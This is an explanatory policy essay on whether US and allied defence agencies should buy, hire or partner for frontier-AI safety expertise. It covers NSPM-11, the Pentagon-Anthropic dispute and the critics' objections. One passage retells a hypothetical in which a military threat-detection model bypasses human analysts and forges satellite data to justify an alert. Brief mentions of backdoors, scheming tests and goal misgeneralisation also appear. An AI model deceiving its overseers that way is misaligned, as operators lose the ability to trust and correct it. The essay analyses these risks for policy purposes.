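# Should Defence Agencies Import AI Safety and Modelling Expertise from Commercial Firms?

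## What defence agencies want from AI firms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can summarise intelligence reports, write software and draft a supply plan. A small number of commercial firms, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, build these models and employ many of the people who study how to make them safe. Defence and intelligence agencies want to use the models, but they also have to decide whether a model is fit for a particular military job. The firms selling the models have much of the knowledge that would inform that decision.

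Should defence agencies import AI safety and modelling expertise from commercial firms, and if so, how and on what conditions? Most of the evidence is American because the leading firms and the largest defence buyer are. Britain, France and China offer comparisons.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential directive to the military and intelligence agencies, sets out what the United States currently wants. It directs agencies to bring in the newest models from several vendors, adapt them to their own missions, and ensure that whatever they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system maintains its performance when circumstances change, even beyond the conditions its designers had in mind. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's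 internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct the system.

An agency can partly check reliability, robustness and controllability from the outside, by running trials and building an off switch into the surrounding software. Steerability is harder to check that way, because the developer mostly shapes the model's behaviour during training, before customers have access to it.

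### Two meanings of "safety"

People who work on AI models and people who certify aircraft both talk about safety, and they often mean different things by it.

AI safety methods are techniques for making a model behave as intended and for finding out when it does not. They include alignment training (teaching the model which aims and limits to respect), safeguards that block dangerous requests, tests of the model's capabilities, and monitoring during use. System safety is an older engineering discipline. Its practitioners list the ways a whole system, including its operators, could cause harm, and show that each is rare enough given how severe the harm would be. For example, a fault that could kill a crew has to be far rarer than one that delays a delivery.

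A planning assistant that helps army staff route supply convoys might refuse every request to help poison a town's water, however cleverly worded, and so do well by the usual measures of AI safety. But if it sometimes misreads maps, it could send a column of fuel trucks over a bridge that cannot bear their weight. That mistake could kill people even though nobody misused the assistant and it pursued no aim of its own. Testing whether it refuses harmful requests would not reveal the fault.

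A system safety engineer would start by counting dangerous errors. Suppose the assistant makes a dangerous map error on one route in a thousand, and the staff plans 200 routes a day. That gives one dangerous route every five days. If an officer checks each route against a list of bridges and catches 19 errors in 20, the interval grows to 100 days, which makes the system twenty times safer without any improvement to the model.

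The arithmetic holds only if the officer keeps checking properly. People tend to stop checking a machine that is nearly always right, which researchers call automation bias. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* that the Pentagon's next step had to be training its users against this bias.

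The two kinds of safety can also conflict over refusals. A consumer firm counts it as a success when a model refuses to help with an attack, but the same refusal is a failure for military staff who have been lawfully ordered to plan one. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". AI safety methods do more than produce refusals, so an agency that wants fewer of them may still want a model that follows its instructions faithfully and flags uncertain grid references.

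### How firms make a frontier model

Modelling capacity is the people, computing power, data and know-how that an organisation needs to train, adapt and study advanced AI models. An agency can use a model every day and have almost none of it. The reason becomes plain from the way a developer makes a model. Practice varies from firm to firm, but the order of work is roughly this:

1. The developer gathers data. Staff collect text, computer code and images, much of it from the public internet, add material that they have licensed or generated with other models, and filter the result. Filtering is already a safety decision, since a firm may choose to strip out detailed writing on nerve agents, for instance. Customers rarely see either the data or the filter.

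2. Next comes pre-training. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model has to predict each token from those before it. After every batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really came next would have received a higher probability. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. What comes out can continue almost any text but has no settled habit of answering questions, or of declining to. The customer observes none of this.

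3. In post-training, the developer turns that raw model into an assistant. It trains the model on examples of good answers, then sets it large numbers of tasks and reinforces the attempts that score well. The scores come from human raters, from other models, or from automatic checks such as whether a piece of code runs. Most alignment training happens here, as the developer settles what the model should refuse and whose instructions take priority. A customer may be able to read a published statement of the rules. The training examples, the scoring and the failed attempts stay inside the firm.

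4. The developer then tests the model, and usually has been testing it all along. Staff measure dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and they red-team the model, which means attacking it on purpose to make it misbehave. They can also examine versions that never go on sale, including early ones and ones without refusal training, which reveal what the model could do if somebody stripped away its restraint. Outside testers sometimes get access to these. Customers generally get a written summary.

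5. Before release, the developer adds safeguards around the model. Separate programs screen requests and answers, standing instructions precede every conversation, and staff watch for misuse. A customer notices a safeguard when it blocks an answer, often without learning which layer did the blocking.

6. Finally somebody adapts the model to a job. The developer, a contractor or the customer may fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples from the customer's own work, or may connect it to databases, maps and other software. This stage the customer can watch from start to finish. Test and evaluation, the formal process by which a defence ministry checks a system before and after it enters service, normally starts about here.

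A defence ministry therefore sees the last step clearly, the two before it in part, and the first three hardly at all. This matters when it tries to fix faults such as the convoy assistant's map errors. If the errors come from a shortage of military maps in the training data, some fine-tuning could fix them. If they come from the way the model processes large images, fine-tuning might help very little. The ministry's testers can count the errors, but to find the cause they may need someone who knows how the developer trained the model, or enough modelling capacity to investigate for themselves.

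Open-weight models change this somewhat. A customer can download the trained weights, run the model on its own computers, study its inner workings and retrain it without asking anyone. But developers usually do not publish the training data or the reasoning behind their choices, so the customer still cannot see most of the early steps.

On a classified network, the firm may not know how its model behaves in military use. The agency holds the records of what users asked and what the model answered, and the firm's safety staff can see them only with security clearances and the agency's permission. The agency can see the model's behaviour in these records but does not know how the model came to behave that way.

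### The organisations involved

The largest customer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the current administration calls the Department of War. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the military's adoption of AI, with a reach that the CDAO's *Organization* page described as "from the boardroom to the battlefield". The office oversees the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that combines intelligence from many sources and supports command decisions. It is also involved in GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. DefenseScoop reported that, by the Pentagon's count, 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months. Since August 2025 the office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief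 Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump had signed an order in September making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. The label can mislead newcomers because researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for hypothetical systems that exceed human abilities. Vincent (2026) noted in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new wording does not mark a technical milestone.

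The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has an AI Security Center, whose title now also includes "Super Intelligence". The centre protects AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. Its web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, defines its task as protecting such systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Most of the work concerns theft, tampering and attack. But when a model does the wrong thing, its user may be unable to tell whether an enemy poisoned its training data or its developer trained it badly, so the centre's work overlaps with AI safety.

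The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories contribute computers and scientists. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons and have the classified facilities needed for this work. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for technical specialists thinking of joining the government, says the department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

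The US government's specialist testers of frontier models work outside the defence establishment. CAISI, a research unit within the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISSI this year. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, leading firms voluntarily let it evaluate their most capable models before release, and its teams cover cyber attack, chemistry and biology, and the hijacking of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). Its standing is uncertain. Horizon observed that NSPM-11 gave the Commerce Department no task, and that some evaluation work might move to the NSA or the laboratories. Britain's counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), also belongs to a civilian department. It tests frontier models and does its own safety research.

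Some AI firms train models, while others deliver them to defence agencies. Anthropic's models first reached the Pentagon's classified work through a partnership with Palantir, and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services supply the secure computers that models run on. There may therefore be two contracts between a military user and the developer that trained the model.

A few independent evaluators also test frontier models. METR, an American non-profit, is best known for measuring the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can finish unaided. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. Both need developers to give them access for their most in-depth tests.

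### Ways to get the expertise

An agency that wants some of this expertise has three routes open to it, and one alternative.

- Buying: the agency pays a firm for a model or for technical services, under a contract that sets out what each side may do.
- Hiring: the agency brings specialists into government, as permanent staff, on a fixed tour of duty, or as reservists whom it can call on when needed.
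- Partnership: the agency and the firm test models or do research together, while each keeps its own staff and its own interests.
- Building in-house: the agency develops models with its own people and computers, or has a government laboratory do so.

In practice these overlap. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four developers were purchases, but *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four contracts included a clause for sharing information in both directions.

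### Timeline

- July 2025: the Pentagon awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, as reported by Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.
- Early 2026: talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic collapse over limits on military use, and the Pentagon names the firm a supply-chain risk, in the account of Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.
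- May 2026: eight companies, Anthropic not among them, agree to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, DefenseScoop reports.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which calls for a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to some frontier models.
- 5 June 2026: the White House issues NSPM-11, on AI in the national security agencies.

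## The case for importing expertise from firms

Trump administration officials, policy researchers and the AI firms disagree about what defence agencies should import. They share most of an argument for importing something:

1. New techniques, for making models safer as well as more capable, appear first where developers train the largest models.
2. The state cannot match those developers' pay, computing power or speed.
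3. Rival states are adopting AI for military and intelligence work.
4. An agency that waits will therefore use worse tools than its rivals, and will understand them less.
5. It should therefore bring in expertise from the firms.

### Why waiting looks costly

Developers keep much of what they learn about a new model to themselves. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, attributes this to competition, and adds that what does become public tends to circulate among experts without reaching officials. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Both models could carry out large cyberattacks mostly by themselves, and the White House hurriedly assembled a task force in response. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

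Pay is the most obvious obstacle to keeping up. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000 a year. The ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, and the scale for senior appointees at $250,600. Computing power for classified work is also scarce. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, obtained 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Pentagon with as much for classified networks. Commercial data centres of the time held tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. Budget rules can also delay purchases for months, because the Pentagon has to label its spending as research, procurement or maintenance, and software under constant revision is all three at once.

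Comparing chip counts somewhat overstates the firms' advantage. An agency needs far fewer chips to run a model than a developer needs to train one, and the Energy Department's laboratories have very large supercomputers. Mahmood also thinks the government could have a secure data centre with the capacity of 100,000 H100s in perhaps 18 months, if Congress ordered one. The claim that agencies "cannot match" the firms is fair for training frontier models under present pay laws and budgets, but much less convincing for testing them. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI could do all the AI readiness work the administration has assigned to it for $84 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter. CAISI had about $15 million in the 2026 financial year.

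The claim about rivals rests mostly on assertion. The White House states in NSPM-11 that competitors kept fielding military AI while bureaucracy held American agencies back. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) traces the Pentagon's entire current strategy to the single premise that the side which learns and fields fastest wins. The public texts of the strategy and of NSPM-11 do not measure how China compares, though the classified annexes may. A rival's haste is also weak evidence that haste works. If China rushed out a planning assistant that misreads maps, for example, the United States would gain nothing by doing the same.

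### Products, quickly and from several suppliers

The White House and the Pentagon mainly want the firms' models. In the AI strategy that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed in January, the Department of War (2026) ordered its AI office to give users the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Hegseth wanted staff to try the tools at once and report back in days. He also wanted to benefit from the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into American AI. He judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that the military should sooner tolerate a model that does not entirely follow its intended aims than go without it.

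The White House followed five months later with NSPM-11, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum, NSM-25, and has four pillars:

- Adoption: agencies look for missions where AI would help, clear away unnecessary barriers, and keep up "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" so that staff get the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation: agencies fit commercial or open-source AI, from large and small suppliers, to their own purposes. Where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, they may customise one or develop their own, and they share the result with other agencies where possible.
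- Assurance: agencies make sure that what they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, by testing it and by preventing any vendor from disabling or altering it without the government's approval.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for its use at every level.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, assessed the policy separately in a joint article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Both saw it as more than a call for speed. Nguyen sees it as the policy of a customer that depends on technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from", and so has to build the means to trust it. Horowitz saw more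 continuity with the Biden policy than the White House admits. Small Wars Journal (2026) likewise reported that the language on human accountability survived, but noted that the administration had discarded several layers of pre-deployment review.

The assurance pillar is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's strategy. He listed test and evaluation among the areas where he wanted "blockers" removed, and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. An official who must field a new model within 30 days and also show that it is robust will sometimes have to choose between the two, and neither document contains a rule for choosing.

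The White House wants several suppliers because the Pentagon came to depend on one. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the classified networks, and Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, describes defence leaders' shock when they realised how much they relied on the firm and that they could lose access to its models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in May that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor", as Government Executive (2026) reported. The Pentagon had signed contracts with four developers the previous July, but these had not given it four usable models for classified work because, as Michael pointed out, fitting a model into classified systems takes much more than putting software on a public cloud. He presented the May agreements with eight companies as a step away from dependence on a single vendor.

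The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 blames single-vendor dependence on the Biden administration's memorandum, but this is only a partial explanation. Anthropic did begin working with the government in 2024, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, but President Trump had been back in office for a year by the time of the dispute.

### People and in-house judgement

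Several policy groups think the government lacks staff who can tell which model to buy and work out why one has gone wrong, and that buying more models won't fill this gap.

Mahmood wants experts inside agencies to decide what to procure, fit it into government systems and advise on strategy. He is as keen on rapid adoption as the White House, but he doubts that procurement staff are ready for it. A federal programme to teach them about AI drew fewer than 15,000 registrations in 2024, while the Pentagon alone has about 186,000 procurement staff. Buyers who do not understand a model have to rely on the seller for much of what they know about it.

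The Institute for Progress puts more weight on questions that sellers have little reason to answer. Officials need to know, for instance, whether a foreign model contains a backdoor (hidden behaviour activated by a particular trigger) or whether an attacker could exploit the AI systems already running on classified networks. A vendor earns little by looking for such flaws in its own product and may lose a contract if it finds one. The institute therefore wants a government team with the skill and access to "produce answers the market won't", and considers CAISI the natural place for it.

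*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), by researchers at the Institute for Law & AI and two other organisations, is about emergencies. In one invented scenario, a Pentagon system that watches for military threats raises the alert level for two task forces in the Indo-Pacific, bypassing the human analysts who are supposed to check its findings. When operators ask it to justify the alert, it produces forged satellite data. They may leave American forces unprepared if they override a correct warning, or start a war if they believe a false one. Specialists examine the logs and find that the model's weights have drifted over months of learning from live data, so that it now treats minor exercises as the start of an attack.

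A second model from another supplier might have contradicted the alert, but the Pentagon would still have needed people to find out why the first had failed and repair the system.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that the government could not afford to keep hundreds of such specialists on staff, and that people still working at the frontier have the most current knowledge. It therefore wants the government to be able to call them in at short notice, an idea the White House took up in NSPM-11 with a reserve of outside experts. The Institute would draw on AI firms, universities, non-profit groups and federally funded research centres (non-profit bodies that do research for agencies under long-term agreements). Its argument therefore supports importing expertise from outside government in general, not just from firms.

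### Joint work and limits on use

The developers offer their models together with continuing help from their own staff, and some want a say in what the models do. They gave their reasons in public statements during a dispute, with contracts and reputations at stake, so those reasons are best read as advocacy.

Like the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, starts from the rivalry with autocratic states. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) calls it existentially important to use AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He says this is why Anthropic sought out classified work and built custom models for national security customers. He then asks for two exceptions, each for a different reason.

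Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, is mainly technical. He accepts that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, but thinks today's frontier models are too unreliable to control them and would endanger American troops and civilians. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but he writes that the Pentagon did not accept.

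Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work but objects to mass domestic surveillance on political grounds. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble these records into a picture of almost anyone's life. He concludes that the law has not caught up with the technology, and that a promise to obey it therefore protects people too little.

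Michael rejected this. According to Pirate Wires, he pointed to the many restrictions and qualification tests that already bind the military, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported that he called the firm's attempt to add stricter limits undemocratic. Amodei (2026) replied a week after his first statement with *Where things stand with the Department of War*, which insists that no private company should take part in operational decisions and that his exceptions concern broad areas of use. The distinction is real, but it does not fully answer Michael's complaint, because a firm that rules out a whole category of weapon influences which weapons the military can have, even if it does not choose targets.

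OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work just as Anthropic's talks failed. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it signed because the military needs strong models when potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems, and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the developers. The company had stayed out of classified work until then because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

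OpenAI reports the same two limits as Anthropic, and a third on high-stakes automated decisions. It still accepted a contract that lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". The company believes its limits will hold because it runs the model only in the cloud, keeps control of the safeguards around it, and has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved in the work. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the agreement does not provide. That argument would be weaker if a weapon could keep a dependable link to a data centre.

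A few days later the two sides added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including by using personal data bought from commercial sources, the practice Amodei had objected to. So the Pentagon was willing to put at least some limits in writing, provided it could regard them as a statement of existing law.

Not all developers want such terms. A source told Axios that xAI had agreed to any lawful use of its models at every classification level (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026).

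### From "the firms are ahead" to "buy from them"

Even if the firms are ahead, the state cannot catch up, and rivals are moving fast, these facts alone do not justify a defence agency buying the firms' models. The agency could instead hire the firms' engineers, adapt an open-weight model, or pay a government laboratory to build something smaller for a narrow task. The White House allows for some of these choices in its adaptation pillar. Buying is justified only if it gets the agency the useful part of the firms' lead more cheaply than the alternatives. That is probably true for many office tasks, but the purchase does not include the developer's knowledge of how it trained the model unless the contract provides for that.

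The Pentagon's hurry also depends on the premise that the newest model is enough better at the military job to justify the trouble of switching. In the convoy assistant example, one dangerous route gets past the checking officer every 100 days. If a new model makes half as many errors and the officer still catches 19 in 20, one gets through every 200 days. But the new model may make unfamiliar mistakes, and if the officer catches only 17 in 20, one gets through about every 67 days, which leaves the convoys less safe than they were with the old model. The officer may eventually learn the new pattern, but the model could be replaced again before then.

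Having several suppliers protects an agency only if it can switch between them, and Michael's own remarks suggest that this is hard. He told an audience in March that Claude was particularly good at coding and that its competitors had other strengths, according to Breaking Defense. Those differences are a good reason to have more than one model, but they also mean that a replacement may do the job less well. Suppliers' models may also share weaknesses, since developers train them on much of the same public text. To find out which faults they share, the Pentagon needs the in-house judgement that Mahmood and the Institute for Progress are asking for.

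The argument for hiring developers' specialists is that new techniques appear where developers train the largest models. If so, those specialists begin to fall behind as soon as they leave. Short tours and reserves partly solve this problem, because their members return to the developers. Even excellent specialists may not prevent bad purchases unless they have access to the models, the logs and enough computing power to run experiments, and unless senior officials will delay a purchase on their advice.

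For joint work to succeed, the firm has to report faults that might lose it a sale, and the agency has to show the firm how the model behaves on classified tasks. A separate question is what entitles a supplier to limit how its technology is used. One answer is that a firm may decline to sell, and that right requires no special knowledge of AI. Amodei relies on this answer when he grants that the Pentagon may choose other contractors. The buyer bears the loss when a firm declines, and Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading firm.

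The other possible answer is expertise, which supports one of Anthropic's two limits better than the other. A developer knows a great deal about whether its model is reliable enough to guide a weapon, and trials could help settle the question. But voters and their representatives should decide how far a government may watch its own citizens, however well a firm understands what its model makes possible. Nguyen would have Congress write the limits on surveillance into law, so that they no longer depend on what a supplier can negotiate or how the executive interprets the word "lawful".

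## The case against relying on firms

Critics dispute that building a model qualifies a firm to judge whether it is safe enough for war or to decide what the military may do with it, though few deny that commercial firms build the most capable models. Some would keep commercial models out of weapons and targeting altogether. Others would let defence agencies buy them but have someone other than the seller judge whether they are safe enough.

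### How safe is safe enough?

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, raises the most fundamental objection. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI firms, and the AI safety organisations around them, of "safety revisionism". By this they mean using the terms of system safety with looser meanings, so that a product appears to meet a standard nobody has applied to it. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, used to be a safety engineer at OpenAI.

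Khlaaf and West start from a scheme proposed by Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civil nuclear power. Engineers estimate how likely a technology is to hurt people, and how badly. Society then decides, through legislators and regulators, how much of that risk it will accept, which sets a threshold for the engineers to meet. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life. He thought it was a sign of autocracy when experts made society's decision as well. Khlaaf and West believe this is now happening with military AI. No legislature has said what rate of failure it would accept, so firms have substituted their own goals, which they justify by pointing to a race with China.

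The complaint centres on three terms:

| Term | Established meaning | AI firms' meaning, according to Khlaaf and West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing a system from harming people, the environment or important assets in a particular setting | Keeping a model to its intended goals and stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading |
| Safety case | An argument, with evidence, that a system meets an existing threshold for one use in one setting | A way of choosing the target itself, or a claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe, with no number attached |
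| Red-teaming | A staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one | Probing a model for harmful answers, then adjusting its safeguards |

The convoy assistant shows why the established meanings matter. Safety engineers grade a protective measure by how often it fails when needed, using four grades called safety integrity levels. A measure at the lowest level fails between one time in 100 and one time in 10, while one at the third level fails at most one time in 1,000. The officer who checks the assistant's routes misses one dangerous error in 20, so the check would meet only the lowest level, and one dangerous route gets through every 100 days on average. With a check at the third level, the average wait would be at least 13 years. Even if a developer correctly assured the army that its model has no hidden aims, the army would not know from this which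 level its check meets.

Khlaaf and West object to general test scores for the same reason. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against rules for that kind of aircraft, not "vehicles" in general. Khlaaf and West also reject the idea that a model is safe enough once it errs no more often than a person, because models fail less predictably and in ways that people do not.

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, prefer purpose-built military models mostly for security reasons. They point out that the commercial model underneath a military version is usually available to the public, so an adversary can practise attacks on a model closely related to the military system. Some attacks extract training data or parts of the model through ordinary access. The commercial model has also learnt from personal data, which a hostile state could exploit for surveillance and targeting.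 A model trained only on military data for one task would avoid much of this exposure and, they argue, do the task better. They conclude that military AI may need to be insulated from commercial models.

A vendor can also change a model after selling it. In remarks that the AI Now Institute republished after the Pentagon awarded its 2025 contracts, Khlaaf cited xAI's Grok, which praised Adolf Hitler after the firm changed its standing instructions. Biddle later found that the same contracts required the four developers to forecast the risks of their own future products for the Pentagon. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest and said that the firms' forecasts so far had contained little evidence and focused on arms races and threats to human survival.

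Supporters of importing expertise reply that delay is also dangerous, because a commander without a useful tool may lose people. Hegseth told the Pentagon to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". Starr himself observed that military organisations give more weight to the welfare of the whole than to the risk to each individual, so a threshold for power stations may not suit an army. The White House also denies that firms are making the decision. Its memorandum NSPM-11 holds commanders and agency heads responsible, allows agencies to develop their own AI where commercial products do not fit, and gave the NSA and other agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verification.

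This is a better answer to the charge that firms have taken over the decision than to the charge that nobody has set a threshold. The White House defines reliability in NSPM-11 but does not give a number or tell anyone to choose one. The Pentagon would not have to borrow thresholds from civilian industry, because its own safety standard, MIL-STD-882, already defines levels of acceptable risk.

The case for purpose-built models is weaker than the case for thresholds. Khlaaf and her co-authors do not compare a purpose-built model with an adapted commercial one on the same military task. Their most serious examples of failure are Gospel and Lavender, systems that Israel used to select targets in Gaza, and they acknowledge that neither is a general-purpose model. Older military systems have also failed. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a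 Washington think tank, describes how a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991. Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. Building a system for the military reduces some risks, but someone still has to look for and count its dangerous errors.

### Judging a model by its mission

A less sweeping objection comes from a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with maps and analyses satellite imagery. The former official argues in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* that nobody should judge a model in the abstract. A chatbot that invents a court case is a nuisance to a law firm, but the same kind of error in war can kill people. General approval of a model as safe for government therefore means little.

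The former official would let a general model do no more than coordinate work. Specialised agents, or ordinary single-purpose software functions, would carry out each task, and the Pentagon would accredit them for that task alone. Developers would help design the tests, so this is an argument for importing expertise on stricter terms. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons, already sets the standard. It requires realistic testing and lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

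Under this approach, the convoy assistant's general model would read the officer's request and pass the destination and the weight of the trucks to a separate route-finder, which would look up the limit of every bridge. Testers could then measure how often the route-finder makes a dangerous error. To be 95 per cent confident that it does so on fewer than one route in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 varied test routes without such an error. For one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000. They would also have to test the two parts together, because even a perfect route-finder can still pick a bridge that is too weak if the model gives it the wrong weight.

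Importers can accept most of this. In NSPM-11, the White House itself asks for AI that is "optimized for their intended use", and it plans a test range for national security work. But importers see a problem with scale. GenAI.mil has more than a million users, who use it for tasks that no official foresaw, and the Pentagon could hardly accredit a model for each task. Hegseth would rather rely on quick feedback from users. In the Department of War strategy, he tells officials to decide future funding mainly by how much people use a system and what it does for the mission.

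Feedback of that sort finds common faults that users notice but is poor at finding rare ones. A route-finder that makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 routes would, at 200 routes a day, make none in about seven weeks out of every eight. During those weeks, busy staff would record high usage and no complaints. Such feedback may be good enough for a tool that drafts memos, so it would be sensible to let users experiment with office work and keep accreditation for tasks where a rare error could kill someone.

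The former official also claims that good AI is the safest AI, meaning that accuracy and safety go together. That is true when a system's only problem is a lack of skill, but a skilled system can also pursue the wrong goal. CNAS describes a program that learnt to play a game in which it had to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge during training, so the program learnt to go right. It looked competent until researchers moved the coin and it still went to the right-hand edge. Making such a system more capable only makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal. Testing for the mission will catch this if the testers change the conditions that held during training, as an enemy will also try to do.

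### Who sets the limits on military use

Even if a model passes every test, someone must still decide what the military may do with it. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon tried to settle part of that question in contract talks, and critics object that neither had the standing to settle it for the country. Voters did not choose Anthropic, and the Pentagon was seeking freedom for itself. Hegseth had ordered it to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the supplier's own policy says. In practice the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to interpret the law, often in secret.

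An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) traces the dispute to gaps in governance that predate the present administration, and argues that contracts cannot fill them. Nguyen asks whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to set the limits.

Contracts are also a poor substitute for public law because the public can rarely read them. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had to sue for more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's AI contracts, and the government had blacked out an entire section of OpenAI's contract on "System Oversight". A supplier may not be able to check that the military respects the supplier's limits either. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

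The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil liberties group, thinks NSPM-11 made matters worse. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) compares the memorandum with the Biden-era policy it replaced. That policy came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, listed others that needed extra scrutiny, and set the minimum steps agencies had to take to manage risk. EPIC finds that NSPM-11 replaced this with a general instruction to respect the Constitution and the law, with little guidance on how. EPIC also objects to the White House's reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover non-citizens in the United States.

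EPIC published this four days after the memorandum, before agencies had written the rules that were to follow. The White House had given officials 90 days to produce a policy on governing AI in national security systems, which could restore some of the lost detail. But it also ordered a classified annex, which the public will not be able to judge. The wording on citizenship is less clear-cut than EPIC suggests, since the same sentence invokes the Constitution without limiting its protection to citizens. Agencies that interpret the sentence for themselves could still choose the narrower reading.

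The importers answer that the military already has democratic authority. In NSPM-11, the White House describes an unbroken chain of command from the democratic process through civilian leaders to the troops. Voters can replace a president but not the head of a company. The firms' own warnings help this argument. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, observes that Anthropic helped persuade people that frontier AI needs controls like those on nuclear technology. The US government then used the same logic to argue that no private firm should control anything so powerful.

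That is a strong argument against letting a supplier set the limits, but it does not justify leaving them to the executive alone. Horowitz agrees that human commanders should answer for the use of AI, but he thinks such accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect outside checks, and he doubts that this White House does.

Congress could set the limits itself, and one committee has begun to do so. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the Pentagon keep records of how the system selects targets and of failures and near misses. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The White House rescinded a similar ban along with the rest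 of the Biden policy.

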